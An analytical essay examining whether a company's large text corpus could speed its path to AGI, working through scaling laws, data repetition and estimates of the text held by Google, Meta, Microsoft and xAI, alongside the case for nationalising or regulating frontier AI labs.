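# Corporate data and the path to AGI, and the national-security case for nationalising AI research

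## The two claims and the background they need

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build one. Two claims about this effort are independent of each other, but together they make a case for the state to take it over.

The first claim is that a company with a very large corpus, a collection of text or other human-made material for training models, could reach AGI sooner than its rivals, or reach a more dangerous kind of AGI. Google, with its scanned books and its copy of the Web, is the obvious example. The second claim is that if AGI is a matter of national security, the state should own or tightly control the projects that build it.

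Joined, the claims make an argument in four steps:

1. A large corpus lets its holder train more capable models than other companies can.
2. That lead in capability brings the holder to AGI first.
3. AGI is a threat on the scale of a weapon, comparable with nuclear arms.
4. A government cannot leave such a thing in private hands, so it must own or control the project.

Any of the four can fail while the others hold. Extra text may add little to a model that has already learned from most of the useful text, and rivals may find substitutes for the extra text. Some evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and runs neither a search engine nor a social network. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. It saw no sign that a shortage of data, computing power or new methods would hold the company back over the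 next twelve months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was not confident in that conclusion, and Anthropic had removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

A lead in capability may also be too short to matter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. A gap of that size may determine who reaches AGI first, but little else unless the lead grows. It could grow if better models help to build better models. METR also estimated, Infobae reported, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace (the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the company's use of AI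 in its own research. But a rival with nearly equal models would get nearly equal help, so to widen its lead the leader would have to keep its best models to itself.

The comparison of AI to a weapon is also open to doubt. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) likened AI's effect on public policy to the effect of nuclear weapons on geopolitics, but in the same sentence he also likened it to the industrial revolution, which was not a weapon. Even if the military comparison holds, it does not follow that governments should own AI research, since they buy many of their weapons from private contractors.

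Because the whole argument requires every step to hold, someone who thought each step 80% likely, given the ones before it, would think the whole argument about 41% likely. But the case for state control does not need every step. If a large corpus gives no advantage, a government could still have reason to take over whichever company gets to AGI by other means, though it would no longer have a reason to single out the companies that hold the most text. If a corpus does give an advantage, the least disruptive remedy might be to open the corpus to others without taking over the company.

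### Google's books and the purchase of DeepMind

The worry about one company's library is older than today's language models. In *Turing's Cathedral*, the historian of technology George Dyson (2005) described visiting Google at the invitation of some of its engineers. Google was then scanning library books and faced a lawsuit from publishers. After his talk, one of his hosts told him that Google was scanning the books "to be read by an AI" rather than by people.

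The remark is weak evidence of Google's plans. Dyson did not name the host or describe any project that would have used the books in this way. He explained the collection's importance in terms of search. He argued that a search engine maps existing answers onto the questions people ask, and that once the map is complete, programs will begin to act on what they find there. He described nothing that resembles training a model on text.

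John Brockman, who published the essay on his website Edge, came closer to the present worry in his introduction, where he reported that some people feared a near future in which "the world's knowledge is privatized by one corporation". He thought governments could only try to catch up. He and Dyson both quoted H. G. Wells, who in 1938 had imagined a "World Brain" that would hold all of human memory. Wells wanted complete copies of it in several countries as insurance against danger, which is nearly the opposite of keeping a corpus in one company's data centres.

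In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company whose founders had set out in 2010 to build general-purpose AI. Press reports put the price between $400 million and $650 million. Google mainly wanted DeepMind's people, who were experts in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that led to today's language models. In MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014), Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, estimated that the world had only about 50 such experts and that about a dozen of them worked at DeepMind. Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, told the magazine that academics came to the company for its computing resources and the size of its teams. He added that Google had a copy of the Web "sitting around" for any researcher who wanted one. The magazine's reporter wondered what the first company with a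 true AI would do with the power it gained, and Bengio replied that industry's work was still far from AI.

That month, members of an online forum long concerned with the dangers of AGI disagreed about what Google intended with the purchase. Some recalled that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had said for years that a perfect search engine would need real artificial intelligence. Others doubted that Google had an AGI team. One member welcomed the deal, reasoning that Google would assign DeepMind's programmers to self-driving cars and so delay anything dangerous.

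Another member guessed that Google expected AGI to need so much computing speed and training data that people would keep a physical advantage over it for a long time. On that view, the need for data would slow AGI down. The claim about corporate corpora starts from the same premise but reaches a less comforting conclusion, because the need for data slows everyone else much more than a company that already has it. The remedies under discussion were mild. They were talking to Google's researchers or holding an independent safety review, like the ones done before the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, started up, and nobody proposed that a state take over the company.

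### How a model learns from text

How training uses text determines whether a library of scanned books could matter in the way Dyson's host implied. A language model is a very large mathematical function, and numbers called weights determine its behaviour. Before training, the weights are close to random and the model produces nonsense.

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. Software splits the corpus into tokens, the units in which developers count text. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a 90,000-word book is about 120,000 tokens, and a million such books are about 120 billion. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts each weight slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this process across the whole corpus. Some predictions require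 only grammar, but others, such as those in a chemistry textbook or a court judgment, are hard to get right without knowing some chemistry or law, which is why a corpus can give a model knowledge and skill as well as fluency.

Training produces the model's weights, and anyone who copies them has the model without needing the corpus or the training run. A thief could therefore match years of work in an afternoon. Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated groups of computers to make their weights harder to steal, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A government that wants control of AGI needs to guard the weights at least as urgently as it needs to own the company.

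Training also requires compute, the amount of calculation used to make or run a model. Developers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute grows with the number of weights and the number of tokens, so a company with a lot of data but too few chips cannot make full use of that data. Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that predict a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data. When Amodei summarised these laws for a general audience, he described capability as rising with computing power and did not mention text. His summary is a simplification, but it shows which input the head of one leading company puts first.

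Developers then add a stage called reinforcement learning, which depends much less on human writing. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Bengio compared the difficulty, in MIT Technology Review, to that of a student who learns the grade on each test but never the correct answers or the reason for the grade. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, specialised in this method, the one that least needs existing text. In December 2013 it had shown that software could learn under such conditions. Its program learned seven Atari video games from the picture on the screen and the score, and played three of them better than an expert human. It did less well at Space Invaders and Q*bert, where the best strategy is harder to see.

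Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a reliable way to score them. It has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a new research direction. If human writing keeps a special value, it may be in such work, where no automatic score exists to replace it.

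### Ownership, control and regulation

The claim about ownership developed separately from the worry about Google's books. A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of its time. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the question of when a government should take charge of such a lab had come up mostly among AI safety researchers, in classified policy discussions and in speculative scenarios. A dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the US Department of War brought it into public view. Anthropic was willing to support national-security work but refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department objected to a supplier having a veto.

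People on both sides of this debate use "nationalisation" loosely. Strictly, it means transferring a company or its assets to state ownership. A government could go further and replace the competing private efforts with a single state project. Soft nationalisation leaves the lab in private ownership but gives the state control over its decisions, such as when to release a model and who may use it. Ordinary regulation sets general rules for every company in the field and leaves each company to make its own decisions within them.

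Soft nationalisation is hard to separate from regulation in practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators embedded in each company, and limit how fast AI may improve itself. These are ordinary forms of regulation. But he also wants the government to be able to temporarily halt development of an advanced system, as The Business Times reported, and an official who used that power often would in effect be running part of the lab.

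The same difficulty affects an essay in The Cairo Review, which argues that soft nationalisation in the United States is "already underway". The essay counts reporting duties, model evaluations and security requirements as the first stage of an escalation towards state control. These early steps are real, but many industries have had comparable duties for decades and stayed private, so the steps do not show where the process will end.

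### What AI systems can do at the end of 2026

AI systems now do a good deal of skilled work unaided, though they still appear to fall short of AGI as defined above. OpenAI's November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, estimated that the company's agents (models that carry out multi-step work on a computer) completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23% in March, though OpenAI was measuring its own products. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated from the company's data, with some adjustments in the agents' favour, that they reach 80% reliability only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. Judgement remains a weak point. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported on 20 November. The strongest models of rival companies are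 close in ability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164.

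## How much a larger corpus improves a model

In 2001 language researchers usually compared their methods on a million words of text or less, although hundreds of billions of words were already online. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) tested several methods on far more text. The task was to choose the right word from a set that writers often confuse, such as "principal" and "principle". Published text already contains the right answers, so nobody had to label anything by hand. According to Data Skeptic's *Very Large Corpora and Zipf's Law*, more text made the methods more accurate, and the paper popularised the idea that simply adding examples would improve results on many language tasks.

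Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), three researchers at Google, turned the idea into general advice in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They compared the Brown Corpus, a collection of one million English words, with a trillion-word corpus that Google had released in 2006. The larger corpus came from unfiltered web pages and was full of broken sentences and spelling mistakes, but they advised researchers to use such data instead of hoping for annotated data that did not exist. In a post on Google's research blog, Pereira (2009) called data "the best ally we have". Halevy and colleagues also pointed out that software could learn how words relate in meaning from the statistics of search queries, which a search company has in abundance.

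All this advice indicated that a larger corpus would improve a model, but not by how much, so nobody could have used it to calculate the improvement from a corpus four times larger.

### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, supplied a formula. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (a parameter is one of the model's weights) on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Then they fitted an equation to the results:

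L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the usual measure of a model's prediction error. For each token, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then the negative of its natural logarithm. The loss is the average of these numbers over a large body of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero. The other symbols are as follows:

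- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training run.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. It is above zero because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. The constant A sets how large this term is, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
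- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited training text. B and β do the same work here as A and α do for size.

Only the last term depends on the corpus. Because β is well below one, returns diminish. With a β of about 0.37, each doubling of the text removes about 22% of the data term, and no amount of text reduces E.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6ND floating-point operations. Each token requires about two operations per parameter to compute the model's prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A developer with a fixed compute budget therefore has to choose between a larger model and more text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters varies with compute raised to the power (α − β)/(α + β), where α and β describe how quickly the model's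 error falls as parameters and tokens increase. Since α and β are nearly equal, that power is close to zero and the best ratio barely changes with scale. Hoffmann and colleagues put it at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. So to make the best use of four times as much text, a company also needs a model four times larger, which takes sixteen times the compute to train.

### Two companies with unequal corpora

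Suppose two companies each train a model with one trillion parameters, one on 15 trillion tokens of text and the other on 60 trillion. The difference of 45 trillion tokens equals about 375 million books of 90,000 words each. Both models have the same E and the same size term, so in the formula they differ only in the data term.

The result depends on the constants, and the first published set was faulty. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered data for 240 of the original training runs from the position and colour of points on a chart in the 2022 paper, then fitted the formula again. They found, and Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed, that the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit. The 2022 paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which was enough on its own to bias the predictions. The faulty constants implied a best ratio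 of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the new ones imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used to train their own model.

| Constants | Data term at 15 trillion tokens | Data term at 60 trillion tokens | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published (B = 410.7, β = 0.28) | 0.084 | 0.057 | 0.027 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding (B = 410.7, β = 0.2849) | 0.072 | 0.049 | 0.024 |
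| Besiroglu and colleagues (B = 2085.43, β = 0.3658) | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0.013 |

With the corrected constants, the total loss falls 0.7%, from 1.881 to 1.869. The first model gives the right token an average probability (geometric mean) of 15.2%, and the second gives it 15.4%. Even an ideal model would reach only about 16.2%, because the loss cannot fall below E. The extra 45 trillion tokens remove about a fifth of the loss that training could still remove.

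Using the extra text also takes much more compute. The smaller run takes about 9 × 10^25 FLOP and the larger one 3.6 × 10^26, four times as much. If the company with less text had the larger run's compute, it could train a model with four trillion parameters on its 15 trillion tokens. By the corrected formula, its loss would also be 1.869, so the other company would have no advantage in prediction.

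The larger model would cost about four times as much to run, though, so a more practical use of the bigger corpus is to train a smaller model. With 60 trillion tokens, a model of about 390 billion parameters would match the loss of the trillion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion, and would cost about 60% less to run per answer. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it leaves out the later cost of running the model. Because developers care about that cost, they deliberately train small models on far more text than the ratio prescribes.

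A large corpus helps a company more if it has a great deal of compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, the company with 15 trillion tokens would train a model with 750 billion parameters, and the one with 60 trillion tokens would train a model with three trillion. The difference in loss would then be about 1.4% instead of 0.7%, but the second company would have to pay for 16 times as much compute.

All these figures extrapolate the formula far beyond the original experiments, in which the largest corpus had 500 billion tokens. A corpus of 60 trillion is 120 times that size. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well the formula, fitted on smaller runs, predicts larger ones, and found that the predictions became less accurate as the difference in compute grew. The constants are imprecise even within the original range. The standard error on B in the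 refit is 1,293, more than half of B itself. The third decimal place in the table is therefore not very reliable. However, with either set of constants, quadrupling the text changes the loss of a trillion-parameter model by about 1%.

### Training on the same text more than once

The comparison so far assumes that each company trains on its text once. The company with 15 trillion tokens could instead train on its corpus four times, which would take the same compute as its rival's single pass over 60 trillion tokens.

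Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how much value text keeps when a model trains on it again. They assumed that a token loses a fixed share of its value with each repetition, because the model has already learned part of what the token can teach. Adding up the shrinking values of all the passes gives an "effective" amount of data, which takes the place of D in the scaling law:

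D′ = U + U × r × (1 − e^(−R/r))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and r is a constant that Muennighoff and colleagues estimated at 15.4, which makes each repetition of a token worth about 6% less than the one before. With U at 15 trillion and R at 3, the formula gives about 55.9 trillion, so four passes over 15 trillion tokens are worth about as much as one pass over 55.9 trillion fresh ones. With the corrected constants, the data term falls to 0.0195, against 0.0190 for the rival's 60 trillion tokens, so repetition closes about 96% of the gap.

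Repetition helps less when the rival also repeats its data. Four passes over 60 trillion tokens are equivalent to about 224 trillion fresh ones. To match that, the first company would need about 37 passes over its own text and more than twice its rival's compute. However often it repeated that text, it could never get beyond the equivalent of 246 trillion tokens. Repetition closes the gap only while both companies are short of compute. Once both have more than enough, the larger corpus is an advantage again, although by then the data term is so small that reducing it further gains little.

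Muennighoff and colleagues tested much smaller models than any frontier lab would build. They fitted the formula to 182 training runs with 7 million to 9 billion parameters, and their longest runs used 900 billion tokens. In one of the larger tests, they trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model on the same 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion tokens. According to their fitted constants, a single pass over the 44 billion would have left the loss about 5% higher than the identical model's, so the repetition closed roughly nine-tenths of the gap. The trillion-parameter model in the example is more than a hundred times larger than the one they tested. No published run among these studies shows whether four passes would still raise the loss so little at that size.

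The formula also leaves out overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and becomes worse at predicting new text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some of their runs, such as those with 44 passes, and removed the outliers before fitting the constants. Four passes are far fewer, and researchers still accept the finding that they lose almost nothing. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), for example, starts from that finding when it considers the case where natural text is scarce. The formula also discounts parameters that exceed what the text can support. The four-trillion-parameter model the first company might have built on 15 trillion tokens would count as having about three trillion, so it would fall slightly short of its rival after all.

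### Scarce text and plentiful compute

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could be if it were trained on a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. They asked because the compute developers use for pretraining grows about fourfold each year, while the text on the web grows by about 3%.

Researchers limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text, about as much as 1,700 books contain, and trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on it many times over. With the usual settings, adding passes over the text helped at first and then made the models worse. Adding parameters had the same effect, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters ended up worse than the one with 600 million. A company that only uses more compute on the same text therefore reaches a limit fairly soon.

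Two well-known techniques moved that limit. One is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if training on the text keeps reinforcing it. Kim and colleagues found that the best setting for their largest models was 30 times stronger than the usual one. The other is ensembling, in which they trained several models on the same text from different random starting points and averaged the models' predictions. One explanation is that each model learns somewhat different patterns, so the average captures more of them than any single model does.

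Ordinary training reached a loss of 3.75 at best. Kim and colleagues estimated that, with strong weight decay, the loss would approach 3.43 as the model grew without limit, and that combining weight decay with ensembling would lower it to 3.17. Ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17. That figure is partly an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched ordinary training on 3.75 times as much text. They repeated the experiment with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and estimated at least a fivefold gain at each size.

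If gains of this kind held at the frontier, they would matter a great deal to the claim about corporate corpora, because a fivefold gain in the use of text is larger than the fourfold difference between the two companies. There are two difficulties. The company with 60 trillion tokens can use the same techniques, and Kim and colleagues' fits predict the same proportional gain at every corpus size. The techniques also need enormous models. The five-model ensemble had 35 parameters for every token of text, where the usual ratio is one parameter for every 20 tokens. At that proportion, 15 trillion tokens would call for 525 trillion parameters. The method can replace text with compute, but at present prices few companies would want to make that trade on a large corpus. (Kim and colleagues did find that they could compress an ensemble of eight into one small model and keep 83% of the gain, which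 helps with the cost of running it but not with the cost of training.)

Later work has increased the gain without changing its scale much. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, hid random tokens in the training text and also trained the model to predict what came next from the damaged version. In models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this lowered the loss further than strong weight decay did alone. They also argue that the standard scaling law has the wrong form for repeated text, because it adds the effects of model size and corpus size separately when the two interact. That criticism applies to the 96% figure in the example above more than to the comparison of fresh text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) argues for a different kind of model, one that learns by filling in hidden tokens and gets more out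 of each repetition.

None of these experiments comes near the size of a frontier model, but they are good evidence that the number of fresh tokens does not set a fixed limit on what a company can build.

### From prediction error to capability

A loss of 1.869 instead of 1.881 means the model predicts text better, but no formula converts that improvement into skill at chemistry or engineering. One reason is that the loss is an average over every token. Most tokens are easy to predict, such as the second half of a common phrase, and many of the rest depend on chance, such as the name a novelist gives a character. The tokens that depend on real understanding may be rare. Users would probably never notice the gain of 0.013 if it were spread evenly over all tokens, but if the same average gain came entirely from one token in a hundred, the model would give the right answer about 3.5 times as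 much probability at those points.

The best-known comparison shows that the link between loss and skill is real but uneven. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They compared it with Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, which was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same compute. Chinchilla's loss, or prediction error, was only about 3.5% lower on ordinary web text, yet it answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

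Chinchilla did better in 51 of the 57 subjects but worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the two models both scored 81.8%. Someone who wanted a system that reasons well would have learned little from the loss about where the model had improved. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of more text, because Hoffmann and colleagues changed the training program slightly and Chinchilla's larger corpus was more likely to contain some of the test material.

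Kim and colleagues ran a more careful check on a smaller scale. They chose their best methods by loss and did not look at any tests of skill until they had finished. The models with lower loss made fewer errors on three simple tests of science and common sense, and the best ensemble beat the best ordinary model by 9% on average. This is good evidence that lower loss means more capability in general, at least among models trained on the same text.

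Comparing models by loss is unreliable when they were trained on different kinds of text, because loss depends on the kind of text a model learned from as well as on how much it learned. Muennighoff and colleagues stopped using loss for this reason in their experiments with different mixtures of text. If one company trains a model on old books and another trains one on computer code, each model will be better at predicting its own kind of text, and their losses won't show which is more capable. The same problem arises with a company's private corpus, since its text is valuable mainly where it differs from everyone else's.

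### Quality and variety of text

The scaling law counts all tokens equally, but developers favour some sources over others. Hoffmann and colleagues drew 30% of Chinchilla's training tokens from books, although books made up about a fifth of the stored text. They went through Wikipedia more than three times but used only about an eighth of their computer code. They also suspected that larger corpora help only if the added text is good, though they called this speculation.

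Muennighoff and colleagues tested this directly on models with 4.2 billion parameters. Starting from 178 billion tokens of web text, they kept only the quarter that a model trained on Wikipedia could predict most easily, and trained on that quarter about twice. The resulting models did better on a set of 19 language tasks than models trained on all the text. Removing duplicate passages did not help in the same experiment. Filtering was more useful on a dirtier corpus. Holding four times as much raw text is less of an advantage if a careful developer would discard most of it, and it is hard to tell from the size of a company's corpus how much the company would keep.

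The variety of the training data has an effect separate from its quantity. When Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of the ordinary text with Python code, the models' average score on language tasks did not fall. Beyond half, it dropped quickly. Scores on two of the tasks jumped as soon as they added any code. One of these tasks required the model to keep track of people and objects through a short story, and the researchers suggest that code may teach a model to follow how things change over a long passage. A company short of ordinary text can therefore make up part of the shortage with code, and its model may gain an ability that more ordinary text would not have given it.

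A small amount of well-chosen text can improve a model more than the scaling law predicts. Under that law, adding 4 billion ordinary tokens to a corpus of 15 trillion would lower the loss by about 0.000003. Kim and colleagues continued training Llama 3.2, a three-billion-parameter model, on 4 billion tokens of web text about mathematics. With standard settings, its average score on three mathematics tests rose from 24% to 31%. Training repeatedly on the same tokens and averaging eight models raised the score to 40.6%, slightly above the 39.2% that standard training achieved with 73 billion tokens of the same material.

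Even a small private archive could therefore matter a good deal if it covers something that public text covers badly. But its owner cannot make up for its size by repeating it without limit. Muennighoff and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeating just 0.1% of the training data a hundred times made the model significantly worse.

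## What text the large firms hold and may use

How much of an advantage a private corpus could give a company depends on how much text everybody else can get. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (2022), which they revised in 2024. They first measured Google's index of the web by searching for 100 words whose frequency in ordinary web text they already knew. From the number of results, they estimated that the index holds about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they put the indexed web at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

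Much of that text is junk. The researchers judged that, after removing duplicates, developers could use only 10% to 40% of it without making their models noticeably worse. They then counted each remaining token three to five times to allow for repeated training, which gives the usually quoted figure of about 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary from the research institute behind the paper, gives a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Because the 300 trillion includes this repetition, the distinct text behind it probably comes to 100 trillion tokens or a little less.

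The largest training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that pace, a single training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. The 2022 version of the paper had forecast that good text would run out by 2024, because it counted only about 10 trillion tokens of books, papers and selected web pages as good. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could train a better model than hand-picked collections of that kind. That result pushed the forecast back, and it also makes a library of scanned books look less valuable for training.

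Developers who publish their token counts have not yet reached the limit. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and one version of Llama 4 on about 40 trillion in 2025. Lockwood, who keeps a list of training sets, gives 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, trained its Inkling model on 45 trillion tokens, according to Willison (2026), though that count includes images, audio and video. If the largest sets had grown 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, they would have reached about 58 trillion by 2026, so the published counts are somewhat below the forecast. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish counts for their leading models, and theirs may be larger.

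Elon Musk has said that AI companies have exhausted all human data, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has spoken of "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disagrees and points out that almost all of these AI models learned from the public web. According to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, Stanford's AI Index for 2026 still cited a range of 2026 to 2032 for when the data would run out.

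New websites are also becoming less useful as a source of human writing. Dolezal and colleagues (2026), whose study the Pew Research Center cites, found that AI had written or helped to write 35% of newly published websites. Copies of the web made before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 may therefore become more valuable. Google has such copies, but so does Common Crawl, a nonprofit that offers its archive for free.

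### Estimates for each kind of text

Educating Silicon's 2024 blog post *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* estimates the stock of text from each source. Its author sought order-of-magnitude estimates and gave few uncertainty intervals. The table combines the post's figures with those of Villalobos and colleagues.

| Kind of text | Trillions of tokens | Uncertainty | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
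| Public web in search indexes | 510 | 130 to 2,100 (95% interval) | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Web text good enough for training | 60 to 160 | A guess, by the author's own account | Educating Silicon |
| All distinct books | 21 | No interval; assumes 180 million books of 90,000 words | Educating Silicon |
| Google's scanned books | 4.8 | No interval; about 6.7 if the books are as long as one DeepMind count implies | Educating Silicon |
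| Scientific papers | 1 | No interval; assumes 180 million papers of 4,500 words | Educating Silicon |
| Speech in YouTube videos | 7 | No interval; assumes that a quarter of videos have useful speech | Educating Silicon |
| Facebook posts | 100 to 140 | Right to within a factor of ten | Both |
| Posts on X (formerly Twitter) | 11 to 17 | Right to within a factor of ten | Both |
| Private messages | 650 to over 1,000 | Very rough; depends on how long companies keep them | Both |
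| Email | 625 for one year; 1,200 for all stored mail | Very rough; depends on how much is spam or duplicate | Villalobos and colleagues; Educating Silicon |

The two email figures measure different things. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that a tenth of the 300 billion emails people receive each day are unique and about 50 words long, which gives 625 trillion tokens for a single year. Educating Silicon assumed far fewer unique emails but counted five years of them. The message figure may be too low. Villalobos and colleagues counted the average WhatsApp message of 5.66 words as 4.5 tokens, but at their own ratio of 0.8 words per token it should be about seven. Meta's apps would then carry about 260 trillion tokens a year instead of 165 trillion.

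Private mail and messages may therefore hold more text than the whole indexed web, while all the world's books hold a small fraction as much. But Villalobos and colleagues calculated that adding closed social platforms and messaging apps to the public web would delay the shortage of training text by only about a year and a half, because training sets were growing so quickly. They thought this text was probably of lower quality than web pages, and no single company has all of it.

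### Google's books, videos and mail

Google said in 2019 that it had scanned 40 million books. Some evidence suggests that its researchers trained models on them, as Dyson's host had said they would. DeepMind used a sample of four million books for Gopher, and a later DeepMind paper lists 20.5 million English books containing 3.4 trillion tokens. Educating Silicon thinks these are the English part of the scanned collection. Google has not said how much of the collection went into Gemini, its current family of models. The whole collection would be about a third the size of Llama 3's training set. The largest pirate libraries have about 31 million books, many of them recent e-books that Google may not have scanned.

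YouTube is harder for a rival to copy. Google has confirmed that it trains AI models on some YouTube videos, and YouTube's terms forbid other developers from downloading videos for that purpose. The New York Times reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had nevertheless transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube video. At 140 words a minute, that is about 11 billion tokens, or less than 0.2% of the useful speech on the site. A model that also learns from images could get much more from the same archive, though nobody has a reliable way to measure that extra information in text tokens.

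Gmail is probably Google's largest store of text. Educating Silicon estimates that it holds around 400 trillion tokens, more than 80 times as many as the scanned books. But Google said in November 2025 that it does not train Gemini on the contents of Gmail, and its terms for business customers forbid it to train general models on those customers' documents without permission. If Google keeps to this, the text in Gmail has no effect on its models.

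Google handles about five trillion searches a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Are Users Moving Away From Google?*. Evidence in the US antitrust case showed that Google trains its ranking systems on the record of these searches. It has not published an account of whether it also trains Gemini on them.

Google's position in search gives it another advantage, which would continue even if every rival had an equally good web crawler. A website can block the crawlers of OpenAI or Anthropic and lose little, but a site that blocks Google's disappears from Google Search. Google offers publishers a setting that keeps their pages out of Gemini's training, but a DeepMind vice-president testified in May 2025 that Google's search division could still train its own AI on those pages.

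### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Meta holds more social text than any of the other firms. It reportedly used none of this text to train Llama 3, but the documentation for Llama 4 lists public Facebook and Instagram posts, and people's conversations with Meta's chatbot, among the training data. Facebook posts alone come to at least 100 trillion tokens on these estimates, and no released Llama 4 model trained on more than about 40 trillion, so Meta must have left out most of what it had. Many posts are visible only to friends, and Meta says that it does not train on private messages between people. WhatsApp also encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them, so Meta cannot read a large share of the estimated message stock.

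Microsoft holds more varied text, through Outlook, the Office programs, LinkedIn and GitHub, the largest site for storing computer code. It says it does not train its general models on business customers' mail and documents. LinkedIn trains models on members' profiles and public posts unless they opt out, a practice it extended to Europe in November 2025. Anyone can crawl the public code on GitHub, and Educating Silicon puts all public code at only 0.8 trillion tokens. Private code may come to 20 trillion, but Microsoft stores only part of it, and it belongs to the customers who wrote it.

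xAI, Musk's AI company, bought X in March 2025. X's terms allow it to train on public posts, and in June 2025 X barred outside developers from doing the same. This is the clearest case of a company closing its corpus to rivals, but the corpus is small. At 11 trillion to 17 trillion tokens, ten years or so of posts come to about as much text as Llama 3's training set, and most posts are very short.

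### Privacy law and copyright

A company's promise not to train on private text is partly voluntary, so the company could change it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission warned in 2024 that quietly rewriting a privacy policy to allow AI training could be illegal. European law is stricter because it requires a legal basis for each use of personal data. After Ireland's data regulator took X to court, the company agreed in August 2024 to stop training its Grok model on posts it had collected from European users that summer. But in May 2025 a German court refused to stop Meta from training on the public posts of European adults. European law has so far protected private messages better than public posts.

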